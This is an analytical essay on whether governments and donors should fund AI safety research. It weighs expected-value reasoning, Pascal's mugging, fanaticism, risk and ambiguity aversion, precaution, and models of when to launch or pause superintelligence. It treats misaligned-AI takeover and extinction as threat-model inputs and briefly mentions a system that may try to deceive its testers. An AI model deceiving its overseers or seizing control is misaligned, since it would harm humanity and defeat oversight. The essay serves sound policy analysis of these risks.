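Some people think that comparing climate change with AI risk belittles the damage people are suffering now by setting it against a disaster that may never happen. The objection is fair when the comparison counts only extinction, because that leaves out harm such as a flood in Bangladesh, which is just as bad whether or not AI is more likely to end the human race. Advisers can avoid this problem by giving ministers two figures for each danger: the expected harm in a typical year and the chance that humanity never recovers from it.

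A high estimate of AI risk is also a weak reason to neglect the climate. If AI had a 35 percent chance of killing everyone before a sea wall was needed, the wall would lose 35 percent of its expected benefit. On Greenblatt's figures, extinction is much less likely than takeover, so the loss would be about 9 percent. Few good climate projects would stop being worthwhile for that reason.

Others object that the comparison treats the two causes as competing when a rich country can easily afford both. At $10 billion a year, the programme would cost about half a percent of what the world invests in dealing with climate change, and the two fields mostly need different experts. A government could raise a tax, borrow or spend less on something else instead of taking the money from climate policy.

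A finance ministry should compare AI research with whatever it would actually cut to pay for it. International public spending on climate fell by 6 percent in 2024, and the amount going to the least developed countries fell by 24 percent, according to Abraham and colleagues. If the $10 billion came from money for adapting to a warmer climate, the world's total adaptation funding would fall by nearly a sixth, and people in poor countries would probably lose protection they need now. If it came from subsidies for solar farms that investors would build anyway, the cut would do very little harm to the climate.

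## Checking whether the argument rests on a disputed decision rule

Many people accept choosing by expected value when the chance of success is 1 in 10 or even 1 in 1,000. Far fewer accept it when the chance is one in a quadrillion, and some critics think the case for AI safety research depends on chances that small.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. He offers to bring back 2,000 times the money the next day. Pascal refuses, because he finds such a large promise even harder to believe than a small one. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Losing the wallet would cost Pascal the equivalent of one happy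 day, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. In happy days, the expected gain is

(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99

Pascal can find no mistake in this and hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have repeated his first answer to the mugger. If his belief in a promise always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, the mugger could not persuade him by promising more. But it is hard to show that belief ought to fall that fast in every case.

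Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007 and presented it as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice. In his version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants a free pint. His argument involves no magic and relies only on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

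### Matthews's critique

The journalist Dylan Matthews used Pascal's mugging against AI safety in a 2015 Vox article about an effective altruism conference. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints part of the article. Matthews often heard that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. He objected that this logic could defend almost anything, including paying a wizard who asked for $10 to save humanity.

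Matthews also doubted that anyone knew the probabilities well enough. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander, 2015) quotes his example, in which a $1,000 donation to MIRI might lower the probability that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, or by a number with more than 60 zeros after the decimal point. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the donation would save 10³⁵ expected lives on the first figure and almost none on the second.

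Alexander replied that nobody should believe the second figure. That figure would make the donation less likely to work than a researcher who has just won the lottery twice in a row is to be hit by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb, all in a given second. He added that people who worry about AI seldom rely on Pascal's mugging and mostly agree that it is a bad argument.

The expected value is large even if we don't know which figure is right. If both are equally likely, their average is half of 10⁻¹⁷, and the donation saves 5 × 10³⁴ lives in expectation. This answers Matthews's complaint about precision but strengthens his complaint about the wizard, because with 10⁵² lives at stake, almost any probability gives an enormous expected value.

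In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Carey accused Matthews of confusing deep uncertainty with deep scepticism. He argued that someone who does not know whether advanced AI is possible, or whether it would be dangerous, should assign probabilities closer to 50 percent than to zero. A reader objected that Matthews was asking about the probability that a $1,000 donation would make a difference, and nobody knows how low that might be. Both points can be right, because they are about different probabilities.

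### Three probabilities

The argument for funding AI research involves three probabilities that people often run together:

- the probability that a catastrophe happens, which the government's advisers put at 35 percent
- the probability that all the research together prevents it
- the probability that one donor's money prevents it

A high probability of catastrophe does not mean that a donation is likely to prevent it. If Bostrom's mugger had offered to stop an AI takeover, a 35 percent risk of takeover would not have made his claim to magical powers any more believable.

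Suppose the $100 billion programme lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points and every dollar contributes equally. A donor who gives $5,000 pays for one part in 20 million of the programme, which lowers the risk by

0.001 ÷ 20,000,000 = 5 in 100 billion

With 8 billion people alive, that saves 0.4 lives in expectation. The table gives the same calculation for larger sums.

| Who pays | Amount | Chance that the money prevents extinction | Expected lives saved |
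|---|---|---|---|
| A donor | $5,000 | 1 in 20 billion | 0.4 |
| The employer of one researcher for 30 years, at $150,000 a year | $4.5 million | 1 in 22 million | 360 |
| A large foundation | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| The government | $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |

The foundation's row matches a figure from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reports their conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by about 1 in 100,000.

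In each row, saving one life in expectation costs $12,500, but whether that is good value depends on what else the money could do. The government's programme would save 340,000 Americans in expectation at $294,000 each, far less than the roughly $10 million American agencies will pay to save a life. The donor could buy bednets instead. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to the Against Malaria Foundation prevent the death of one young child for every $3,710. At that price, $5,000 saves about 1.35 lives, over three times as many as the AI research would save in expectation.

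The comparison is closer if returns diminish. If every doubling of yearly spending brings the same gain, a donor who gives now, before the government's money arrives, achieves about three times as much per dollar as the programme does on average. The $5,000 then saves about 1.2 expected lives, nearly as many as the bednets would.

None of this counts future generations, and leaving them out limits how small a probability the argument can use. On the simplest valuation of the loss, spending $100 billion is worthwhile only if it has at least a 1 in 34,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A donor who counts everyone alive today would need about a 1 in 6 billion chance to prefer AI research to bednets. If the donor also counted 10⁵² future lives, a chance of about 1 in 10⁵² would be enough. Matthews's critique is therefore a serious problem for a small donor who counts all those lives, but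 it hardly affects a government that counts only its living citizens.

### Votes and seat belts

People often act on small probabilities without anyone accusing them of bad reasoning. Carey quotes Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, who estimated that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning for combining a low probability with a high payoff. Carey thought it would take a lot of argument to show that AI safety work was much less likely to succeed than campaigning. On the figures in the table, Carey is roughly right about a researcher's career but wrong about a $5,000 donation, which is 2,000 times less likely to matter than a volunteer at the low end of Wiblin's range.

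Elections also differ from research in that the voters together are certain to decide the result. If 20 million people each gave $5,000 to AI research, their money would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction.

Greaves and MacAskill use a comparison with road safety. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that wearing a seat belt is a tiny sacrifice, so the habit does not show that people should make large sacrifices for such small chances. Drivers can also think of wearing one as a policy for a lifetime of driving, which carries about a one in 100 risk of death.

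The effects of a government's safety rules add up across people as well as over time. A road rule that lowered each American's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 would save around 3,400 people, and the actual number would almost certainly be close to that. A research programme that lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save the same number in expectation, but would almost certainly save nobody. Both improve each citizen's chance of survival by the same amount, so a government that acts for its citizens has a good reason to value them equally, though some people will prefer the road rule because it is almost certain to save lives.

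### The dispute over fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any certain gain. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also applies it to disasters, so that a tiny chance of an extreme enough disaster is worse than any certain bad outcome. Expected value theory leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

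Most people want to reject fanaticism, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that doing so has unwelcome consequences. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Then he offers 100 years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely changes the odds. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

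Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- The last ticket, or one like it, really is better than the first. They call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- At some point the person should refuse an exchange, however much larger the new prize is, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. They call this timidity.
- Each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first, so "better than" does not carry along a chain.

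An upper limit on value is perhaps the most natural explanation of timidity. If a million happy years are already close to the best possible result, ten million cannot be worth any extra risk. But limiting the total value of the world has a strange result, which Wilkinson calls the Egyptology objection. The more happiness there has already been, the closer the world is to the limit and the less any further happiness adds. Someone deciding whether to take a gamble today might therefore have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though they can't change it.

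Wilkinson defends fanaticism, while admitting that it feels wrong. In the main example, a donor with $2,000 can save one life for certain or fund research into an exotic form of matter that has a tiny chance of supporting infinitely many happy lives. Under expected value theory, the donor should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson thinks people's reluctance to accept this deserves little weight, because people reason badly even about ordinary small probabilities. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

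Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanaticism would give people no usable guidance. Nobody can be completely sure that an infinitely good outcome is impossible, so if any chance of infinite value is better than any finite good, people should spend their lives chasing infinite value and ignore everything else, including finite catastrophes. An argument that ranks AI risk reduction above malaria prevention by counting 10⁵² future lives can lose in the same way to any story about infinitely many.

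### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Under this rule, Pascal would refuse to hand over his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* examines the same rule, which is one of several that donors can choose in a tool for planning their giving.

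One of Monton's reasons, as Wilkinson explains it, is that people live only once. A gambler who could repeat a bet often enough would receive close to its expected value on average, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one in a quadrillion bet. Wilkinson answers that the world contains countless people making separate decisions, so even long shots eventually succeed if everyone takes them. That works for independent bets, but not for donations to AI research, which all go towards preventing the same catastrophe, and that catastrophe will happen once or not at all.

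It is harder to say whose probability has to be tiny for Monton's rule to apply. Suppose people ignore any chance below one in a million. At the rate in the table, the probability for the government's programme is a thousand times the threshold. A donation of $110 million counts in full, but a donation of $90 million counts for nothing, and the $5,000 donation is far below the threshold. If 20 million people gave $5,000 each, they would save 8 million lives in expectation, yet under the rule each of them would be right to keep the money.

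*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests two repairs. People could let the weight they give to a probability fall smoothly to zero instead of dropping suddenly, and they could judge a small donation as part of a collective effort. A reader objected to the second repair because one donor has very little influence over what everyone else gives to prevent catastrophes, whereas drivers who talk themselves out of wearing a seat belt today will probably do so again.

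Judging contributions together at least separates research from the mugging. If everyone in the world gave the mugger a wallet, the chance that he had magic powers and would keep his word would still be 1 in 10 quadrillion. If enough people pay for research, the chance that their money matters rises to 1 in 1,000. A donor who sees the gift as part of a joint project can reasonably ignore the mugger and still give to AI safety, whereas a donor who considers only their own effect would follow Monton and buy bednets. The government pays for the whole project, so its chance of making a difference is high enough to count on either view.

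### Risk aversion

A person can also reject expected value theory without ignoring any probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory for people who give bad outcomes more weight than expected value theory does. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with a birdwatcher choosing between a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 species, but choosing the first seems perfectly rational.

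When there are only two possible outcomes, the theory values an option at

worse outcome + R(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and R is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) is just p, the formula gives expected value. Pettigrew's moderately risk-averse person has R(p) = p^1.5. An even chance of seeing 100 species is then worth 35 species for certain.

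This attitude slightly strengthens the case for the government's programme. When the risk of catastrophe is 35 percent, each small increase in the probability of survival counts for 1.21 times as much as it does under expected value theory, so the strictest break-even falls from 0.021 percentage points to about 0.017. If the risk were 90 percent, each increase would count for less than half as much as under expected value theory, because a risk-averse person gives little weight to an unlikely good outcome.

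The effect on a donation's value depends on what the donor is averse to. If the donor cares about whether humanity survives, the $5,000 is worth 1.21 times as much as before, or about 0.5 lives. If the donor instead wants to avoid wasting the money, the relevant chance is 1 in 20 billion, and the donation is worth about three millionths of a life under the same formula. This second view also makes the government's 1 in 1,000 chance worth much less. On the simplest valuation, the programme's benefit falls from $3.4 trillion to about $108 billion, barely more than it costs. But citizens presumably care about whether they survive, as in the first view, rather than whether their government was responsible.

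### When risk aversion counts against survival

Pettigrew reaches a much more disturbing conclusion by adding a third kind of future, in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery, perhaps enslaved by a small group of rulers. His model gives this future a probability of 1 in 10 million, gives a billion years of happiness a probability of 1 in 100,000, and treats the miserable future as being as bad as the happy one is good. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1 in 100, and mediocre futures make up nearly all the remaining probability.

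Under expected value theory, the happy future matters 100 times as much as the miserable one, so preventing extinction is good. With R(p) = p^1.5, the weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future then matters nearly five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures slightly more likely, so with these weights it makes things worse overall. A moderately risk-averse longtermist would have to conclude that a painless end to humanity was better than the status quo.

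Pettigrew does not recommend acting on this result. He remains neutral, but expects many readers to take it as evidence that the longtermist's account of value is wrong. The result also depends on the happy future being very unlikely. If the happy future had a 10 percent chance and the miserable one 0.1 percent, the ratio of their probabilities would be the same, but the happy future would get about 21 times the weight of the miserable one, and the conclusion would reverse.

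The argument depends on futures that last a billion years, so it should not change the verdict for a government that counts only people now alive. A longtermist donor has more reason to take it seriously. AI takeover could also produce a miserable future, so preventing it may lower the chance of both misery and extinction. Methods for making AI systems obedient could help a small group of rulers stay in power, so a risk-averse donor might prefer research that also makes such abuse harder.

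Buchak thinks that people who choose on someone else's behalf should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless they know that person's own attitude. Pettigrew agrees in part. He thinks a climber roped to seven companions should turn back if a fall would injure them all, even if most of them would rather go on. But he thinks Buchak's rule is too strict for governments, which may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens would refuse the risk. A government that gave its cautious citizens extra weight would have slightly more reason to fund the programme at a 35 percent risk, as long as it left Pettigrew's distant futures out of the calculation.

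### Unknown probabilities

Many people dislike bets with unknown odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, they would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix of red and black. Ambiguity aversion differs from risk aversion, which applies even when people know the odds.

A strict ambiguity-averse rule judges each option by the worst expected result that the evidence allows. Suppose the advisers think the risk of catastrophe is between 2 and 35 percent, and that the programme would reduce it by between zero and 0.1 percentage points. In the worst case, the risk is 35 percent with or without the programme, but the programme also costs $100 billion. The rule therefore rejects the programme, even though the risk is at the top of its range. It would accept the programme only if the lowest plausible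 risk reduction were above the break-even level.

A milder rule gives equal weight to the worst and best cases. Under this rule, the programme reduces the risk by 0.05 points, more than twice the strictest break-even. But if the advisers cannot rule out that the research would raise the risk by 0.1 points, the two cases cancel and the programme no longer breaks even. Ambiguity aversion can therefore undermine the government's case, because the effects of the research are uncertain. Better evidence about those effects would do more to address this problem than a more precise estimate of p(doom).

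The same attitude gives a small donor another reason to choose bednets, since researchers have measured their effects. Some other rules for imprecise probabilities would not settle the choice. Wilkinson notes that such rules may leave people indifferent between two options or unable to rank them.

### Precaution

Precautionary rules, a possible alternative to expected value, are meant for dangers that nobody can measure well. They differ widely in what they require. One simple version is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule gives the government no reason to fund the research programme, because the worst possible outcome is human extinction with or without it.

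A modest version of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of proof is no excuse for delaying measures that are worth their cost. Under this version, ministers could not reject the programme merely because nobody can prove that AI is dangerous, but they would still need to estimate what the research achieves. The government and the donor would therefore each reach the same verdict as under expected value.

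Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid any activity that might cause a catastrophe until someone shows that it is safe. Such a rule could block alignment research that might also speed up AI. But blocking that research might also cause a catastrophe, so the rule can forbid both doing the research and blocking it. The rule is clearer when applied to AI companies, because they are creating the danger.

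Price suggests a limit of about one in 10 million for species-threatening AI, which is a numerical precautionary rule. The programme in the example would lower the risk from 35 percent to 34.9 percent, and a second cut of the same size would leave it almost as far above the limit. A government that accepted Price's limit could still fund the research, but it could not let companies build such systems while the risk remained near 35 percent. A donor who accepted the limit would have little reason to fund research merely because each dollar bought a small reduction, and more reason to support work that could bring the risk below the limit.

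## Asking whether research is the right thing to buy

Besides Price's limit, expected value itself gives a reason to think that research is too mild a response to a 35 percent risk. If it justifies spending $100 billion to remove a few hundredths of a percentage point, it seems to justify a much bigger sacrifice to remove all 35 points by never building the dangerous systems. Critics can say that the argument therefore proves too much. People who find a halt absurd have a reason to distrust the argument, while those who accept the argument may regard research as a distraction.

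An initial calculation supports the critics. By the formula in Jones's spending model, a typical American would give up 81 percent of consumption for ten years to remove a 35 percent risk of death. A halt would require a far smaller sacrifice, because people would keep roughly their current living standards.

But that calculation omits the benefits advanced AI might bring people, which a halt would give up and research would not. The comparison therefore depends on how large those benefits are, and especially on whether advanced AI would help people live longer.

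| Option | Best case for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research alone | It is cheap, and one country can start without anyone's agreement | It may remove very little of the risk |
| Research with a delay | Researchers have time to finish before the dangerous systems arrive | People die whom AI medicine might have saved |
| A halt | It removes nearly all the risk if everyone complies | The benefits never come, and someone has to enforce it |
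| Faster development | Cures come sooner, and AI helps against other dangers | Researchers have less time |
| Wider resilience | It limits the damage from many kinds of failure and misuse | It may not stop a takeover |

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an article that reached its final form in 2024, works out how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year that it runs. Another year is worthwhile as long as

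yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. For an average American it is about six, and 1 percent times six is less than 10 percent, so society should begin. As people grow richer they value their lives more, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should carry on for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, at the rate Jones uses in his spending model, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction for 57 percent more consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, then under either assumption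 they should not begin.

The faster rate makes people cautious because it puts a ceiling on wellbeing. If today's consumption is set at 1, a year of life at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. That value is 6 today and approaches 7 as consumption grows, so growth can't improve life by more than a sixth.

Extra years of life have no such ceiling. Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble at the start, and the table shows the largest risk of extinction that people should accept. In the columns with longer lives, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

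| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling adds about the same) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| As in the spending model | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the middle row, a government should refuse a 35 percent risk of catastrophe even if AI would otherwise double lifespans and make everyone infinitely rich. It should accept the risk if it fell to about 30 percent. Spending $100 billion on research could lower the risk that far only under the more optimistic cost estimates.

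The refusal depends on how heavily Jones discounts the future. When he gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk with longer lives rises above 90 percent, because a lower death rate benefits every later generation. Without longer lives, it falls to about 3 percent or less, because extinction would eliminate all those generations. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. People who think extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than the table shows.

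Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their best outcome is "cornucopia", in which an AI system with humanity's goals runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit. They compare it with takeovers by misaligned AI that kill everyone immediately, or do so later by accident or after the AI gains a new ability. If research cannot eliminate the risk, the planner in their model would often choose not to build such AI at all. The exception is when wellbeing has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal for safety. So people who disagree about whether to build these systems can still agree that research is worth funding.

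### When a halt needs near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want an international treaty, with no end date, banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to exist eventually. They suggest that after a very long delay, a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition.

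Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence soon would almost certainly kill everyone. On that view, a halt gives up very little, but for someone who puts the risk at 35 percent, it gives up a 65 percent chance of success.

Bostrom thinks critics are wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, since a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and those now alive have roughly 40 years left on average. If AI medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence at once would then raise life expectancy whenever

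(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33.3 percent. A 35 percent risk is just over it, since 65 percent of 60 years is 39, one year less than people can expect without AI.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about years that are further off. The table applies his 3 percent discount rate to both cases.

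| Remaining life if the launch succeeds | Largest acceptable risk, no discounting | Largest acceptable risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

These limits apply to the risk that everyone dies, but the advisers' 35 percent is the risk of a takeover. If half of people survived a takeover and lived out their normal 40 years, launching would give people an average of 46 years in the modest case without discounting, so it would be the better choice for anyone who cared only about lifespan.

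If AI would end ageing and people value distant years fully, a permanent halt is therefore justified only when catastrophe is nearly certain. If the medical gains are modest, a 35 percent chance of catastrophe can justify one. Either way, never launching is much harder to justify than declining to launch at today's level of risk.

### Waiting while researchers work

If research makes AI safer over time, a government can wait. In Bostrom's basic model, which does not discount, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

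(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + λ)

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate (1 in 40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and λ is the rate at which research lowers the risk. He does not give results for a starting risk of 35 percent, but they can be calculated from the formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its level | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 35% |
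| 10% | 6 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 1% |

In the model, launching at once is best even at a 35 percent risk if safety work isn't reducing that risk, because waiting only adds deaths. But launching at once wastes safety work that is going well, so research and delay are worth much more together than apart. A government that plans to fund one should probably plan for the other. The best wait is also longer when AI medicine would add fewer years of life. It is 16 years if people would gain only 20 extra years and the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

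*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. The original results omitted some cases where pausing was best because of a programming error. Houlden released corrected code in August 2025, and its results include those cases.

Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good late, once systems exist that match people at most mental work. Researchers can then test those systems directly and use them to help with the work, so he assumes that the risk falls fastest in the first few months and then ever more slowly. If such systems already existed, his model would recommend waiting 1.3 years when the starting risk is 20 percent and between 1.3 and 4.1 years when it is 50 percent. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice assumes that people can safely study a system that may be trying to deceive them, and that someone will be able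 to stop when stopping means giving up the most. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that ordinary people also care about their children's lives and about the world not ending. Bostrom replied that concern for children is roughly cancelled by younger people's concern for their parents, which would favour an earlier launch. His reply does not address the wish for the world to go on, which many people hold strongly. He does say that the analysis covers only the interests of people now alive and recommends no particular policy.

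### A five-year delay, worked through

Suppose a government could arrange a five-year delay in launching the most dangerous systems. The comparison below is between lives, and every input is an assumption:

- The world has 8 billion people, and 170,000 of them die each day, or 62 million a year.
- Without the delay, the launch happens now, with a 35 percent risk of takeover.
- Research during the delay lowers the risk to 25 percent.
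- Half of humanity dies in the average takeover, as Greenblatt estimates.
- If the launch goes well, AI medicine prevents half of all deaths from the first day. If there is a takeover, it prevents none.
- Every country complies, and lost economic growth does not count.

The delay removes 10 points of risk. The lives it saves in expectation are

10% × 50% × 8 billion = 400 million

Over five years, 310 million people die, and AI medicine could have saved half of them if the launch had gone well. The delay therefore costs

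310 million × 50% × 65% = 101 million lives

On these assumptions, the delay saves about 300 million more people than it loses. The numbers saved and lost would be equal if the delay reduced the risk by only 2.5 percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI medicine would prevent | Lives lost to a five-year delay | Risk the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 million | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 101 million | 2.5 points |
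| 100% | 202 million | 5 points |

The assumption about medicine is optimistic about AI, since new treatments would need clinical trials and factories before they saved anyone. Counting lives instead of years also favours launching now, unless AI would end ageing. If each patient saved by AI lived another 20 years, and each victim of a takeover lost 60, the delay would save about 12 times as many years of life as it lost.

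The 10-point cut in risk is the weakest input. Research would have to lower the remaining risk by about 6.5 percent every year, and nobody knows whether it can. A delay can also backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. For example, work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, chips and algorithms could keep improving so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends, or a temporary pause could become permanent. If a delay had a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 10 points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by 10, the expected cut would be 2 points, less than the 2.5 needed to justify the delay.

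A halt that removed all 35 percentage points of risk would save 1.4 billion people in expectation. Expected deaths from the delay would exceed 1.4 billion after about 35 years if AI medicine could have prevented every death, or after about 70 years if it could have prevented half. By this count, a long halt can be worthwhile, but a permanent one eventually does more harm than launching today, unless the chance of takeover is much higher or AI medicine much weaker than assumed. Someone who counts future generations would put far more weight on survival.

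Research alone looks small beside these numbers. At the 0.039 points that Jones's assumptions imply, the $100 billion programme saves about 1.6 million people worldwide. But it involves no loss of life, and a ministry can start it without persuading China.

### Harm that people cannot undo

The strongest economic argument for caution at lower levels of risk is that some mistakes are permanent. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry decides when to adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. An industry that has already adopted it when disaster strikes may be unable to go back. Leaving aside what an industry gains by adopting later, it should switch only when

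extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose there is a 35 percent chance that the technology is disastrous and, if it is, a 10 percent chance each year that the disaster happens. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous has dropped to about 17 percent. So the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

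Slower adoption can be better when a technology is more productive. If AI's power to do harm grows with its power to produce, faster growth makes a disaster worse. It also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefit comes later. Companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by industry or, where those are impractical, a temporary ban in the industries where AI could do the most harm.

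The model fits disinformation or failures in schools better than it fits AI takeover. It assumes the chance of disaster does not depend on how many industries use AI, and keeping AI out of hospitals would not help if one laboratory's system could seize power. Years without a disaster are also poor evidence of safety when each new system is more capable than the last. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans prefers small experiments to a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit them. That is a good approach to harms that start small, but a government that fears takeover would need experiments whose failure it could contain.

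### Getting through the danger faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued against delay in a 2020 paper that he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, humanity can already build technologies that might destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. As people get richer, they value their lives more and buy more protection, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk for a while.

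If the dangerous period lasted 20 years with a 2 percent risk each year, the total risk would be 33 percent. Faster growth that raised the yearly risk to 3 percent but halved the period would lower the total to 26 percent.

The argument for faster progress works when danger builds up over time, as the danger of nuclear war does in a long standoff. It fails if each new advance brings the danger, as seems true of much of the risk from AI, because moving faster then only gives researchers less time to prepare. AI could still help with pandemics and other dangers that build up over time. Aschenbrenner's model also supports more safety research, since wealth makes people safer in it only because they spend some of that wealth on protection.

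### Present harms

Some critics think money for preventing a possible catastrophe should instead go to people AI is already harming. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) covers harms such as the loss of skills through overreliance on chatbots, damage to friendships and care, economic costs for marginalised people, and pollution. Its remedies include AI tools that do not hold conversations and chatbots that give users more control.

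A $100 billion programme against present harms would have to meet the same standard as the research programme and prevent at least $100 billion worth of harm. The research has much larger potential benefits, but for present harms officials could measure whether skills recovered or pollution fell. A minister who dislikes unknown odds therefore has a fair reason to spend some of the money on present harms.

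Reducing catastrophic AI risk and addressing AI's present harms compete less than the argument between their supporters suggests. Many remedies for present harms are rules about what companies may sell, how they treat workers and what they must disclose, which cost the Treasury little. The two causes compete mainly for officials' time and political attention.

### Resilience and reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want society to prepare for advanced AI by reforming its institutions and becoming more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They treat alignment as one of many defences and resilience as the most neglected. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They still expect people and organisations to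 set the pace of change, but they also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

Their main reason for looking beyond alignment is that highly capable models will probably remain widely available, so making one company's model safe does not stop somebody from misusing another's. A country with good defences against cyberattacks and new pathogens is safer whichever model the attacker uses. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that people have detailed plans for building and aligning powerful systems but say little about how to prepare society for them. The Future of Life Institute would add decentralised technologies, threat monitoring and the preservation of knowledge.

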